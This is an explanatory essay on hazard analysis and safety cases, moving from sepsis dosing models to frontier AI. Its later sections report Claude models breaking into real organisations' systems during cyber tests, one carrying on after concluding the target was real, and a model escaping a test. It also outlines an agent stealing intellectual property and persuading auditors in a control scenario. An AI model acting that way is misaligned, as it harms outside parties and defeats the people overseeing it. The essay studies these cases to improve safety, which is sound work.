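Jia and colleagues then focused on the hazard of sudden dose changes. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so blood pressure follows the dose quickly. A sharp drop in the dose can cause dangerously low blood pressure, kidney failure or a heart attack, and a sharp rise can cause a stroke or disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors therefore normally change the dose gradually. This hazard would be easy to miss when testing a model, because two consecutive doses can each look reasonable alone.

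### Causes and requirements

The team looked for the causes of a sudden dose change by working backwards from the bedside. For each activity in the chart, they asked how it could go wrong by itself and how it could pass on an error from an earlier one. They listed 19 possible causes.

| Where the cause arises | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Giving the drug (1–6) | Kinked line; pump failure; line disconnected from the patient; drug missing from the bag or syringe; nurse prepares the wrong dose; nurse adjusts the dose badly |
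| The doctor's final decision (7–9) | Doctor doesn't check the current dose; doctor's own first choice contains the jump; doctor accepts a jump that the model recommended |
| The model (10–14) | Features that describe the patient too poorly; coarse reward function; unsuitable cost function; badly tuned settings; unsuitable training data |
| Data entering the model (15–19) | Corrupted data; another patient's data; wrong values, for example from a mix-up of units; another patient's test results; incorrect test results |

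Only five of the 19 ways this hazard can arise lie in the model, so a developer who examined only the model would miss the other 14.

The model can affect the patient only through what it recommends to the doctor. Jia and colleagues therefore defined its dangerous failure as recommending a sharp change in dose. They derived one requirement from this failure and five more from its causes inside the model.

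| Requirement | Content | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Sudden changes in the recommended dose stay close to clinician practice | The failure itself |
| R1 | The features are sufficient to allow control of sudden changes | Cause 10 |
| R2 | The reward function recognises the desired clinical outcome | Cause 11 |
| R3 | The cost function penalises hazardous behaviour | Cause 12 |
| R4 | Developers tune the model's settings on separate validation data | Cause 13 |
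| R5 | Developers select patients by recognised criteria for sepsis | Cause 14 |

A safety requirement is supposed to be testable. R4 and R5 are testable because anyone can check whether the developers followed the procedure. R1 and R2 leave more to judgement, and R0 doesn't set a numerical threshold for closeness.

### How the model learns a dosing policy

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that aims to maximize total reward over time. Jia and colleagues adapted a published reinforcement learning model. It takes 47 patient features as input, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and the drugs already given. It chooses among 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The median doses at the five vasopressor levels are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per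 kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min). Doctors usually consider doses above 0.5 mcg/kg/min high.

The agent receives a reward of +15 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −15 if not. Intermediate rewards depend on a score of organ failure and on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are under stress. Survival alone would be a poor training signal because, as Catling, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data-driven decision support for individualised cardiovascular resuscitation in sepsis*, any single dose has only a weak causal link to an outcome months later.

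The agent learned from records of what doctors gave patients and what happened next, without trying treatments on patients itself. The records came from MIMIC-III, a large public database of intensive care data. For each patient state $s$ and action $a$, a neural network estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward expected from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. The policy is to recommend the action with the highest value.

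### Finding the jumps and training them away

Jia and colleagues tested this policy on the records of 2,160 patients held out from training. They counted a patient's largest change in vasopressor dose from one step to the next as hazardous if it exceeded 0.75 mcg/kg/min. Doctors had made a change that large in 60 patients (3%), while the original policy recommended one in 756 (35%).

The training hadn't discouraged such jumps, because the reward depended only on survival, organ function and lactate. The model's creators had checked that its policy looked reasonable, but Jia and colleagues found the jumps because the hazard analysis had given them something specific to count. This is their best evidence for safety-driven design, though it isn't conclusive, because an intensive care doctor reading the recommendations might have noticed the jumps too.

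The team then made two changes. They gave the agent a new feature, the relative change from the patient's previous vasopressor dose. Reinforcement learning of this kind assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past, so the features have to include whatever the agent needs to remember. They also added a penalty on large jumps to the loss function, which they call the cost function. The new loss is

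$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_{\text{target}} - Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big] + \lambda_1 \max\big(|Q(s,a;\theta)| - Q_{\text{thresh}},\, 0\big) + \lambda_2 \max\big(|V_{\text{change}}| - 0.75,\, 0\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network, $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the recorded cases, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for numbers that set how much each penalty counts.

The squared term measures how far the network's estimate is from a target:

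$$Q_{\text{target}} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta'\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the patient's next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The current network picks the best next action, and a second network with older weights $\theta'$ estimates its value, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. If $r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the second network estimates the action's value at 10, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.9$. A current estimate of 9 would add $1.9^2 = 3.61$ to the loss.

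The $\lambda_1$ term was already in the original model. It penalises value estimates above a threshold $Q_{\text{thresh}}$, which discourages the network from predicting implausibly large rewards.

The term with $\lambda_2$ is new. $V_{\text{change}}$ is the recommended vasopressor dose minus the previous one. The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 mcg/kg/min and grows in proportion to any excess. For example, going from no vasopressor to the top level exceeds the limit by 0.036 mcg/kg/min and adds a penalty of $0.036\lambda_2$.

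As printed, the new term in this formula gives training no direction in which to adjust the network's weights. Training makes small changes to the weights, each in a direction that lowers the loss. But the recommended dose is one of five fixed levels, and a small change almost never alters which level has the highest value. Jia and colleagues also describe the term as a penalty on the $Q$ values themselves, which could guide training, and their code may work that way. They report the combined effect of the feature and the penalty, so we can't tell from the result how much the penalty contributed.

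After retraining, the policy recommended a large jump in 170 of the 2,160 patients, or 8%. That is 77.5% fewer than before.

### Whether 8% is close enough

Jia and colleagues concluded that the modified policy satisfies R0. But 8% is still nearly three times the doctors' rate of 3%, and the team had not set a limit in advance for judging the policy. If doctors had to approve all the model's jumps, they would need to stop them in about two-thirds of the affected patients to bring the rate back to 3%.

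The threshold is also lenient. Using the median doses, moving from the lowest non-zero level to the highest changes the dose by 0.746 mcg/kg/min, just under the limit. The test therefore counts almost no changes except jumps between no vasopressor and the maximum. A policy could pass it by recommending the lowest non-zero dose first and the maximum immediately afterwards.

A developer could also reduce the rate to zero with a few lines of ordinary code that block every recommendation above the limit, but this would prevent the large changes that a collapsing patient may need. Presumably some of the doctors' 60 jumps were of this kind, in which case the ideal rate is above zero. Nobody knows what that rate is, and the totals don't show whether the model's jumps were in the patients who needed them.

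Using doctors as the standard fits poorly with the project's purpose. Researchers turned to reinforcement learning because they suspected that doctors' dosing could be improved, and a model that improved on it would have to differ from it. The standard is easier to defend for sudden changes in dose, because doctors deliberately avoid them for known physiological reasons. It would be much harder to defend for a requirement about the size of a dose.

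The test also used records of patients whom doctors had treated. If a patient had received the model's doses instead, their condition would soon have differed from the records, and the model's next recommendation might have differed too. Jia and colleagues ran no clinical trial. They present the analysis as a way to reduce risk before a pilot study, and the results support that use better than any claim about patients' health.

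### Barriers and the safety case

The team gathered its findings in bow-tie diagrams, which put an unwanted event in the middle, the threats that could cause it on one side and its possible consequences on the other. The barriers between them are groups of controls that make the event less likely or less harmful. One diagram centres on the model's failure. Its threats include the unsuitable cost function, which has three controls against it, one of which is the new penalty. A linked diagram centres on the sudden dose change. Its threats include the model's failure and ordinary nursing hazards such as the kinked line, whose control is the infusion pump's alarm.

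The diagrams make it easy to check the controls against the list of causes, but they don't show that a control works. For example, the doctor is meant to be a barrier against jumps in the model's recommended dose, but cause 9 is the doctor accepting such a jump.

Another barrier is interpretability. To see what drives the model, the team trained a random forest to imitate it and ranked the features by how much the forest relied on them. The organ failure score came first, as it did for doctors, and the modified policy relied more evenly on other sensible measures. But the team had discarded the dose size, so the forest only learned to predict whether the model recommended any vasopressor. Doctors therefore can't use the ranking to spot a jump in dose, even though it is listed in the safety argument as a barrier against one.

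All this evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators require one in the defence, nuclear and railway industries, and the National Health Service in England requires one for health software. Jia and colleagues wrote theirs in Goal Structuring Notation, which lays out the argument as a tree. Rectangles hold goals, the claims the argument has to support. Rhombuses hold strategies, which explain how smaller goals add up to a larger one where that isn't obvious. Circles hold the evidence, and diamonds mark unfinished parts.

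The tree's top claim is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis is controlled. The team chose "controlled" because nobody could eliminate the risk. They split the claim into one about fluids, which they left undeveloped, and one about vasopressors. They then divided the vasopressor claim by hazard and developed only the branch for sudden dose changes. In that branch, they argue that six barriers are diverse and effective. They show how they met R1 to R4 under the barrier for model design, and give the 35% and 8% figures as evidence under the barrier for evaluation.

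The diamonds show a regulator how much work remains. The tree covers one hazard of one drug, and five other vasopressor hazards and everything about fluids still need the same argument. The notation is less helpful for judging the evidence, since a circle looks the same whether the evidence in it is strong or weak.

### The AI Clinician and AMLAS

A second study involving Jia, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor et al., 2022), covered more hazards. It examined the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning model that a group at Imperial College London published in 2018. The model also recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its developers divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks and sorted every block into one of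 750 groups of similar cases.

Festor and colleagues followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a general method from the University of York. AMLAS requires engineers to trace each requirement on a learned component back to a hazard of the whole system, much as R3 traces back to an unsuitable cost function and from there to a sudden dose change. It covers the life of a model, from safety requirements through data management, training and validation to deployment. Developers repeat the process, using evidence from each version to improve the next. Festor and colleagues worked on the requirements and the training, but left out data management, which the original publication had covered, and field testing.

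Clinicians on the team defined four hazardous scenarios in which a patient receives far too much or too little of one or both treatments. The team then counted how often doctors had treated patients this way in the MIMIC-III records. Pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure roughly indicates whether a patient has enough fluid in their circulation.

| Hazardous decision | Times the condition arose | Times doctors took the decision |
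|---|---|---|
| A: no vasopressor and little or no fluid, with blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B: maximum vasopressor, with blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C: no fluid, with blood pressure of 55 or less and low central venous pressure | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D: maximum fluid, with blood pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of fluid already accumulated and high central venous pressure | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

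The original AI Clinician made fewer of these decisions than doctors did in scenarios A, B and D, and the difference in C was not statistically significant. The significance test treats every decision as independent, although many were made for the same patient a few hours apart, so it probably overstates the certainty.

Festor and colleagues then added a penalty of 30 points, chosen by trial and error, to the reward for any decision that fitted one of the scenarios, and retrained the model. Out of 984,269 decision points, they report 21,489 hazardous decisions by doctors (2.2%), 20,079 by the original model and 18,929 by the retrained one (1.9%). The counts for doctors in the table add up to 22,489. Some decisions might have been counted under two scenarios, but a difference of exactly 1,000 looks more like a mistake.

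The retrained model made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than doctors, according to the published total. But it made only 1,150 fewer than the original model, a reduction of about 6%. In University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), two of the researchers call these decisions "unquestionably dangerous" and compare them to a self-driving car reversing into a wall. The retrained model still recommended nearly 19,000 of them in the same data it had learned from. One likely reason is that the model gives everyone in each of its 750 patient groups the same dose, so it can't treat patients with very low blood pressure differently from others in their group.

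Some of the decisions may not have been dangerous. Doctors left very low blood pressure almost untreated about half the time, and they did so more often in patients who were relatively well. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have knowingly tolerated the low pressure. They also acknowledge that some dying patients probably remained in the data, and that doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose, for instance after certain brain haemorrhages. A model penalised for such decisions might learn to treat patients who don't need it. The retrained model did recommend low doses of vasopressor more often.

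Festor and colleagues argue that the extra safety reduced performance only slightly. They estimated the reward each policy would have earned, and got a median of 99.5 for the original model, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for doctors. The retrained model's reward includes the new penalties, so some drop was inevitable, and one can't tell from the two scores whether survival would change. More fundamentally, Catling and colleagues explain, nobody can know from old records how a patient would have fared on a different treatment. Doctors also choose treatments for reasons that aren't in the records, which can make one policy look better than another when it isn't.

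Jia and colleagues judged their model by how closely it matched doctors, whereas Festor and colleagues wrote rules that doctors themselves often broke. The lists of hazards also differ. The earlier study was mainly concerned with sudden changes of dose, which are not among Festor and colleagues' four scenarios, although Jia worked on both studies. Festor and colleagues mention further hazards they had not yet defined precisely, such as giving a large amount of fluid to a patient with heart failure.

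### Evidence from clinical use

No randomised trial of a reinforcement learning model for sepsis dosing seems to have reported results by October 2026. Catling and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2021 and found 26 reinforcement learning studies of fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. Of these, 22 used versions of the MIMIC database, three tested their model on outside records, and only one included any prospective validation.

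The AI Clinician has gone further in testing than most such models. Its developers ran it in "shadow mode", where off-duty intensive care doctors reviewed its recommendations for recent British patients, and the recommendations did not affect treatment. They planned to follow this with Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, a 64-participant feasibility study with the model running in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. The study was meant to prepare for a large randomised trial. Imperial expected to finish it in June 2023, but last updated the registry entry in February 2023 and does not seem to have published results.

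The largest recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), addresses the narrower decision of when to start a second vasopressor, vasopressin, in patients already on norepinephrine. The researchers used reinforcement learning to develop a rule on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on the records of another 10,845, most of them from other hospitals. In those other hospitals, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors had started it in 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). For a patient with a 40% risk of death, that odds ratio would correspond to a risk of about 35%.

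An effect of that size would save many lives, and testing in several hospital systems makes the study much stronger than one that relies on MIMIC alone. But it is retrospective, and patients whose doctors happened to agree with the rule may have differed in ways the records don't capture. Kalimouttou and colleagues ran several checks for this, but only random assignment could rule it out. The *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* compares a lower and a higher fixed threshold for starting the drug in 2,050 patients. It should show whether earlier vasopressin helps in general, but not whether the learned rule picks the right patients.

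Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, offer some evidence about the doctor as a barrier against bad advice. They compared an AI system's recommendations with past treatment in 6,928 patients. The recommendations improved on doctors' decisions overall but were significantly worse in complex cases, where doctors are most likely to want help. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex treatment decisions. Those who saw the system's plain recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, while always following the advice would have given 31.8%. The physicians evidently corrected a good deal of bad advice, but they did so in an experiment, without the workload of a real intensive care unit.

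## Hazard analysis of whole systems and of general-purpose models

Hazard analysis takes a good deal of expert time, and a developer might prefer to test a system until it looks safe. But tests reveal little about rare failures. Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, that the trials are independent, and that $n$ of them pass without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that the developer can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

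$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, a system's true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A developer would need about three million such trials to show that the system fails less than once in a million uses, and would have to start again after any important change to it.

The bound is even weaker if the trials are not independent. Suppose a developer runs each of ten scenarios 100 times, for 1,000 trials in total. If the scenario determines whether the system fails, the developer has tested only ten independent cases, and the system could fail in up to 26% of scenarios.

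The trials also have to resemble use, and with language models they often don't, partly because some models can recognise a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Long tasks give a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one is about 0.1% in a test of ten steps and about 10% in a task of 1,000 steps.

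### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards that arise from how people, organisations and machines interact. Engineers use it in aviation, carmaking, rail and defence. It treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens because no person or device kept the system within safe limits. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages, which the hospital with the dosing model can illustrate.

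The analysts begin by listing losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, such as a patient's death from a wrong dose. A company may also list damage to its reputation. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to these losses. In the hospital, one hazard is that a patient receives a vasopressor at a rate that doesn't suit their current blood pressure. Negating a hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy, in this case that the rate must suit the patient's current blood pressure.

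Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller may be a person, a team, a program or a language model. It issues control actions and receives feedback about their effects. The doctor tells the nurse what dose to give, the nurse sets the pump, and the bedside monitor shows both of them the patient's blood pressure. Each controller also has a process model, which represents the thing it controls. The nurse's process model includes which drug is in the syringe, and this information may be out of date.

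The analysts then take each control action and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. There are four kinds of unsafe control action. For the nurse raising the infusion rate, they might be:

- Omitted: the nurse doesn't raise the rate when the patient's blood pressure collapses.
- Harmful: the nurse raises the rate for a patient whose blood pressure is already high.
- Mistimed: the nurse raises the rate half an hour late, or before replacing an empty syringe.
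- Wrong duration: the nurse leaves the rate high after the patient has recovered.

These closely resemble the guidewords of SHARD. At this stage the analysts ignore any existing safeguards and don't ask about causes.

In the last stage, the analysts write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the nurse might be looking at an old reading, or might set the right rate on a pump that doesn't respond. The analysts then derive a safety requirement from each cause.

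### Accidents without a broken part

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that starts from components. Engineers list every part, the ways it can fail and what each failure would do to the rest of the system. Many also score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. An FMEA of the hospital would find the kinked line and the stalled pump.

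A hazard analysis that examines each part separately could easily miss an accident in which every part works. Suppose that a dosing model treats the last recorded dose as the current one, and that the hospital updates its records every hour. A nurse correctly stops the drug after the patient's blood pressure rises. Forty minutes later the pressure falls, the model recommends a small increase on the recorded dose, and the doctor reasonably accepts it. The patient goes from nothing to a high dose at once. No component has failed, but the model used an outdated dose and nothing in the system corrected it.

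Mylius gives this as an advantage of STPA, but accepts that other systematic methods may find the same causes. He also lists HAZOP, from which SHARD was derived, among the traditional methods that leave gaps. The sepsis study weakens this contrast between STPA and traditional methods, because Jia and colleagues used SHARD and still found most of their causes outside the model. How much a team includes in the system probably matters as much as which method it uses.

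### Applications to language models

In 2025, Mylius examined the safety frameworks of the leading AI developers and found mentions of workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has since set out a process for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, informed by ISO 42001 and other standards. ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so following it does not commit a developer to a method like STPA.

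Mylius tried the method on a scenario from *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. In the scenario, a company uses a language model to write code and run experiments as an agent, a program that plans and acts by itself. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, so a weaker model and human auditors check its work. Mylius chose one loss, the theft of the company's intellectual property, and one of 18 hazards that could lead to it. He listed unsafe control actions throughout the company and traced four of them to possible causes.

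Some of the causes were technical. In one scenario, a command to clear the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nobody finds out because nothing checks that the command worked. Other causes were human or organisational. An auditor approves bad work because the agent has persuaded them to, or the safety team spots a theft in progress but delays the shutdown because managers want the research finished. A better detector of suspicious code would not prevent that delay, since the team has already detected the theft.

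Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. His demonstration shows little more than that. Korbak and colleagues had not meant their sketch to be exhaustive, so adding to it was not a hard test. There was also no comparison group of experts who spent the same amount of time on the same scenario without STPA, and Mylius worked from a published description rather than a real company's systems. He recommends a trial on a real system with the developer's cooperation.

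The best evidence he cites for the method's value comes from ordinary software. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. According to the company's account, they found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for less than a year of one person's work, though it rests on a judgement made after the incidents were known.

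Other researchers have applied similar ideas to both narrower and wider systems. Mylius cites Dobbe's 2022 case for bringing system safety to AI, and 2024 case studies in which Rismani, Dobbe and Moon traced unsafe control actions to losses in AI systems with narrow purposes. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a research assistant in which one agent assigns searches to several others and combines their findings. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find. In STPA's terms, the developers were controllers without feedback until they added a record of each step. Before then, they couldn't tell whether the agents had written poor queries, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools.

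### An example from Anthropic's cyber evaluations

On 30 July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. An outside partner, Irregular, supplied the exercises. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

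Anthropic also ran these tests without the safeguards it puts on its public models, since they were meant to measure what the models could do. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped from a test, and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had found all three incidents.

Anthropic's post doesn't contain an STPA. The analysis that follows is the author's own, based on the facts in the post.

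The loss is unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems or data. The hazard is that a model instructed to attack can reach machines outside the exercise. The first constraint is that such a model must have no route to those machines. The second is that if it reaches one anyway, someone must find out and stop it quickly.

Anthropic's evaluation staff are at the top of the control structure. They start and stop the tests, write the instructions and rely on Irregular to build a closed environment. That environment limits the model, which controls the machines inside it. Feedback could come from a network check, the logs or the model's written reasoning. The main control actions could be unsafe in each of the four ways.

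| Kind of unsafe control action | In the evaluations | Missing constraint or feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | Nobody halts a run when the model reaches an outside machine | Live monitoring, with authority to halt a run |
| Harmful | Anthropic starts a run on machines with internet access | No run starts before someone has tested every route to the internet |
| Mistimed | Anthropic stops the tests in July, months after the earliest incidents | Regular review of transcripts and network logs |
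| Wrong duration | A model continues after signs that its target is real | An instruction to stop and report when a target may be real |

The loss scenario depends on a false process model. Anthropic's staff wrongly thought the environment was closed, and they passed this mistake on to the models in their instructions. A model that found an outside machine therefore had reason to treat it as part of the exercise. The instructions may have removed a safeguard, because a model without them might have been more likely to question what it had found. They also set no limits on where the model could search.

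The models' written reasoning contained useful feedback, but nobody was reading it. In all four runs that affected one of the organisations, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly rejected it. The newest of the three, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. A monitor that read this reasoning during the runs could have alerted somebody in April. Anthropic could not rely on a warning from outside either, since neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

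Removing the ordinary safeguards, which Anthropic believes would have blocked the behaviour, also made containment more important. A further constraint is therefore that nobody should switch off one barrier without fresh evidence that the remaining one works. A contractor's assurance is weaker evidence than a test of the connection.

Most of these constraints match the remedies in Anthropic's post, which include checking internet routes beforehand, monitoring runs live, reading transcripts more thoroughly and telling the model which systems are in scope. This is unsurprising, because missing safeguards are much easier to find once one knows what happened. FMEA might have caught part of the problem, since an engineer could list "network isolation absent" as a failure mode of the environment. It would have been less likely to reveal that the instructions, which worked exactly as written, made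 the failure harder for the model to recognise.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as people intend. It has an obvious interest in that description, although it also criticises how far Mythos 5 went. In STPA, a model that continues against a real target and a company that starts a test on a connected machine have each taken an unsafe control action, and each needs a constraint, so the analysis doesn't have to choose one party to blame.

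The incidents also show how a hazard analysis can find problems that sampling misses. Of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, six were involved in the incidents, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have missed all six about 96% of the time. A simple test of whether the machines could reach the internet could have exposed the hazard before the first run.

### From hazards to a safety case

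A hazard analysis can supply the structure of a safety case. Mylius suggests starting from the claim that a system is safe to deploy in a certain context and dividing it into claims that each loss has been prevented. Preventing a loss depends on preventing certain hazards, preventing each hazard depends on certain control actions, and keeping those actions safe depends on dealing with the loss scenarios that could make them unsafe. Evidence that the safeguards work supports the lowest-level claims. When the system changes, the developer can trace which claims depend on the part that changed.

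This kind of argument needs very good evidence for its most basic claims. Suppose it depends on safeguards against 20 loss scenarios, the developer is 99% sure that each one works, and the doubts are independent. The chance that all 20 safeguards work is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. That calculation also assumes that the developer has thought of every scenario.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Including development has proved important, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents both happened before any release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models improve.

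On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of a model's training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover three things:

- Alignment: developers review the training tasks, penalise models that cheat, and keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to disguise it.
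- Containment: developers repeatedly attack their own test environments to find gaps, using models from the training run, and keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring: a live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and can pause a run automatically.

The guidelines include the live monitoring and automatic pause that the Anthropic evaluations lacked, but they don't cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. OpenAI describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. This is a fair description of the document, which lists good practices but doesn't yet contain an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

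By November OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of containment. It relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains more access. This resembles the reasoning in STPA, where the safeguards a model needs depend on what it can affect.

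In December 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that every developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass agreed capability thresholds. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also a property of the model alone, so two copies have the same perplexity even if one can only answer questions and the other controls a company's servers. A developer could use a threshold to decide when to do a hazard analysis, but not as a substitute for the analysis.

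### Whether a general-purpose model has a function to analyse

An engineer who analyses a pump knows what it is for, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose language model, which can write poems, give medical advice or operate a computer. There seems, therefore, to be nothing definite for a hazard analysis to cover.

STPA largely avoids this difficulty, because analysts study a system that contains the model. They need to know what the model can reach, who can stop it and how anyone would notice a problem. In the Anthropic example, none of the constraints depended on what else Claude can do. Mylius likewise analyses the company around the model and treats the model's inner workings as a separate research subject.

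Hazard analysis of a whole system works best when the developer controls the deployment. Thousands of companies may build products on one model, each with its own control structure, and the developer sees few of them. If the developer publishes the model so that anyone can run it, its only control action is the decision to publish. A new version of the model can also undermine an old analysis. Anthropic says that a test range containing only fictional targets may look low-risk, but that this judgement has to change as models become more capable.

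### Whether a list of hazards can be complete

OpenAI's guidelines include a heading on the completeness of the remaining risks. Commenting on it in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he continues "to worry about the enumeration pattern". He praises the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A system cleverer than its analysts might find a route they had not listed. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) raised the related concern that developers' frameworks neglected indirect causes and catastrophes involving several models at once.

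Mylius replies that a systematic method divides the search into small questions and makes the coverage easier to check. This is true, but the questions only concern what is in the diagram. If Anthropic's staff had drawn their control structure in March, they would probably have left out the internet connection, because they believed there wasn't one. Checking every arrow for the four kinds of unsafe action would not have added the missing arrow. They could still have found the problem in the last stage, by asking what would happen if a controller's beliefs were false, but only if they had thought to question that belief.

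Two independent teams can estimate how many hazards they have missed with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so a reasonable guess is that its 15 hazards are half of the total, which would be 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five would remain. The estimate will usually be too low, because teams with similar training find the same obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones.

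No such estimate can show that a list is complete, so a developer also needs protection that doesn't depend on the list. Hansson's lifeboats, for example, help whatever sinks the ship. Similarly, an automatic pause can stop a run whenever a monitor detects something suspicious, whatever the cause, and cutting a training cluster off from the internet blocks many attacks that nobody has thought of. An incomplete list is still useful if the developer treats it as incomplete.

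### Whether the result depends on the analyst

Two competent teams may analyse the same system and produce different lists, as the two sepsis studies did even though they shared a researcher. Mylius responds to the criticism of subjectivity by pointing out that data on severe AI accidents are scarce and that numerical methods can break down for events without precedent. That is a good reason to use judgement, but it doesn't show that different analysts would agree.

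One possible remedy is to have language models do part of the work, which would also reduce the cost. Mylius thinks STPA suits this because it consists of small, well-defined tasks whose results people can check. He also cites Graydon and Lehman, who concluded in 2025 that using language models to write safety arguments should be considered experimental until research shows it works. A model may give more consistent answers than a group of people, but it can also repeat the same mistake each time.

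*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) addresses this problem by applying STPA to the tools that perform STPA. Its control structure includes the language model, the software that validates the model's output, a voting procedure, a gate that controls what leaves the tool, and an engineer on call. This reveals the tool's own hazards, but someone still has to check that analysis. Planting known hazards in a system and counting how many each team or tool finds would be more informative, much as Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations to see which measures detected the damage.

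### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Whoever writes a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and looks for evidence to support it. This can fail badly, as it did with the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades.

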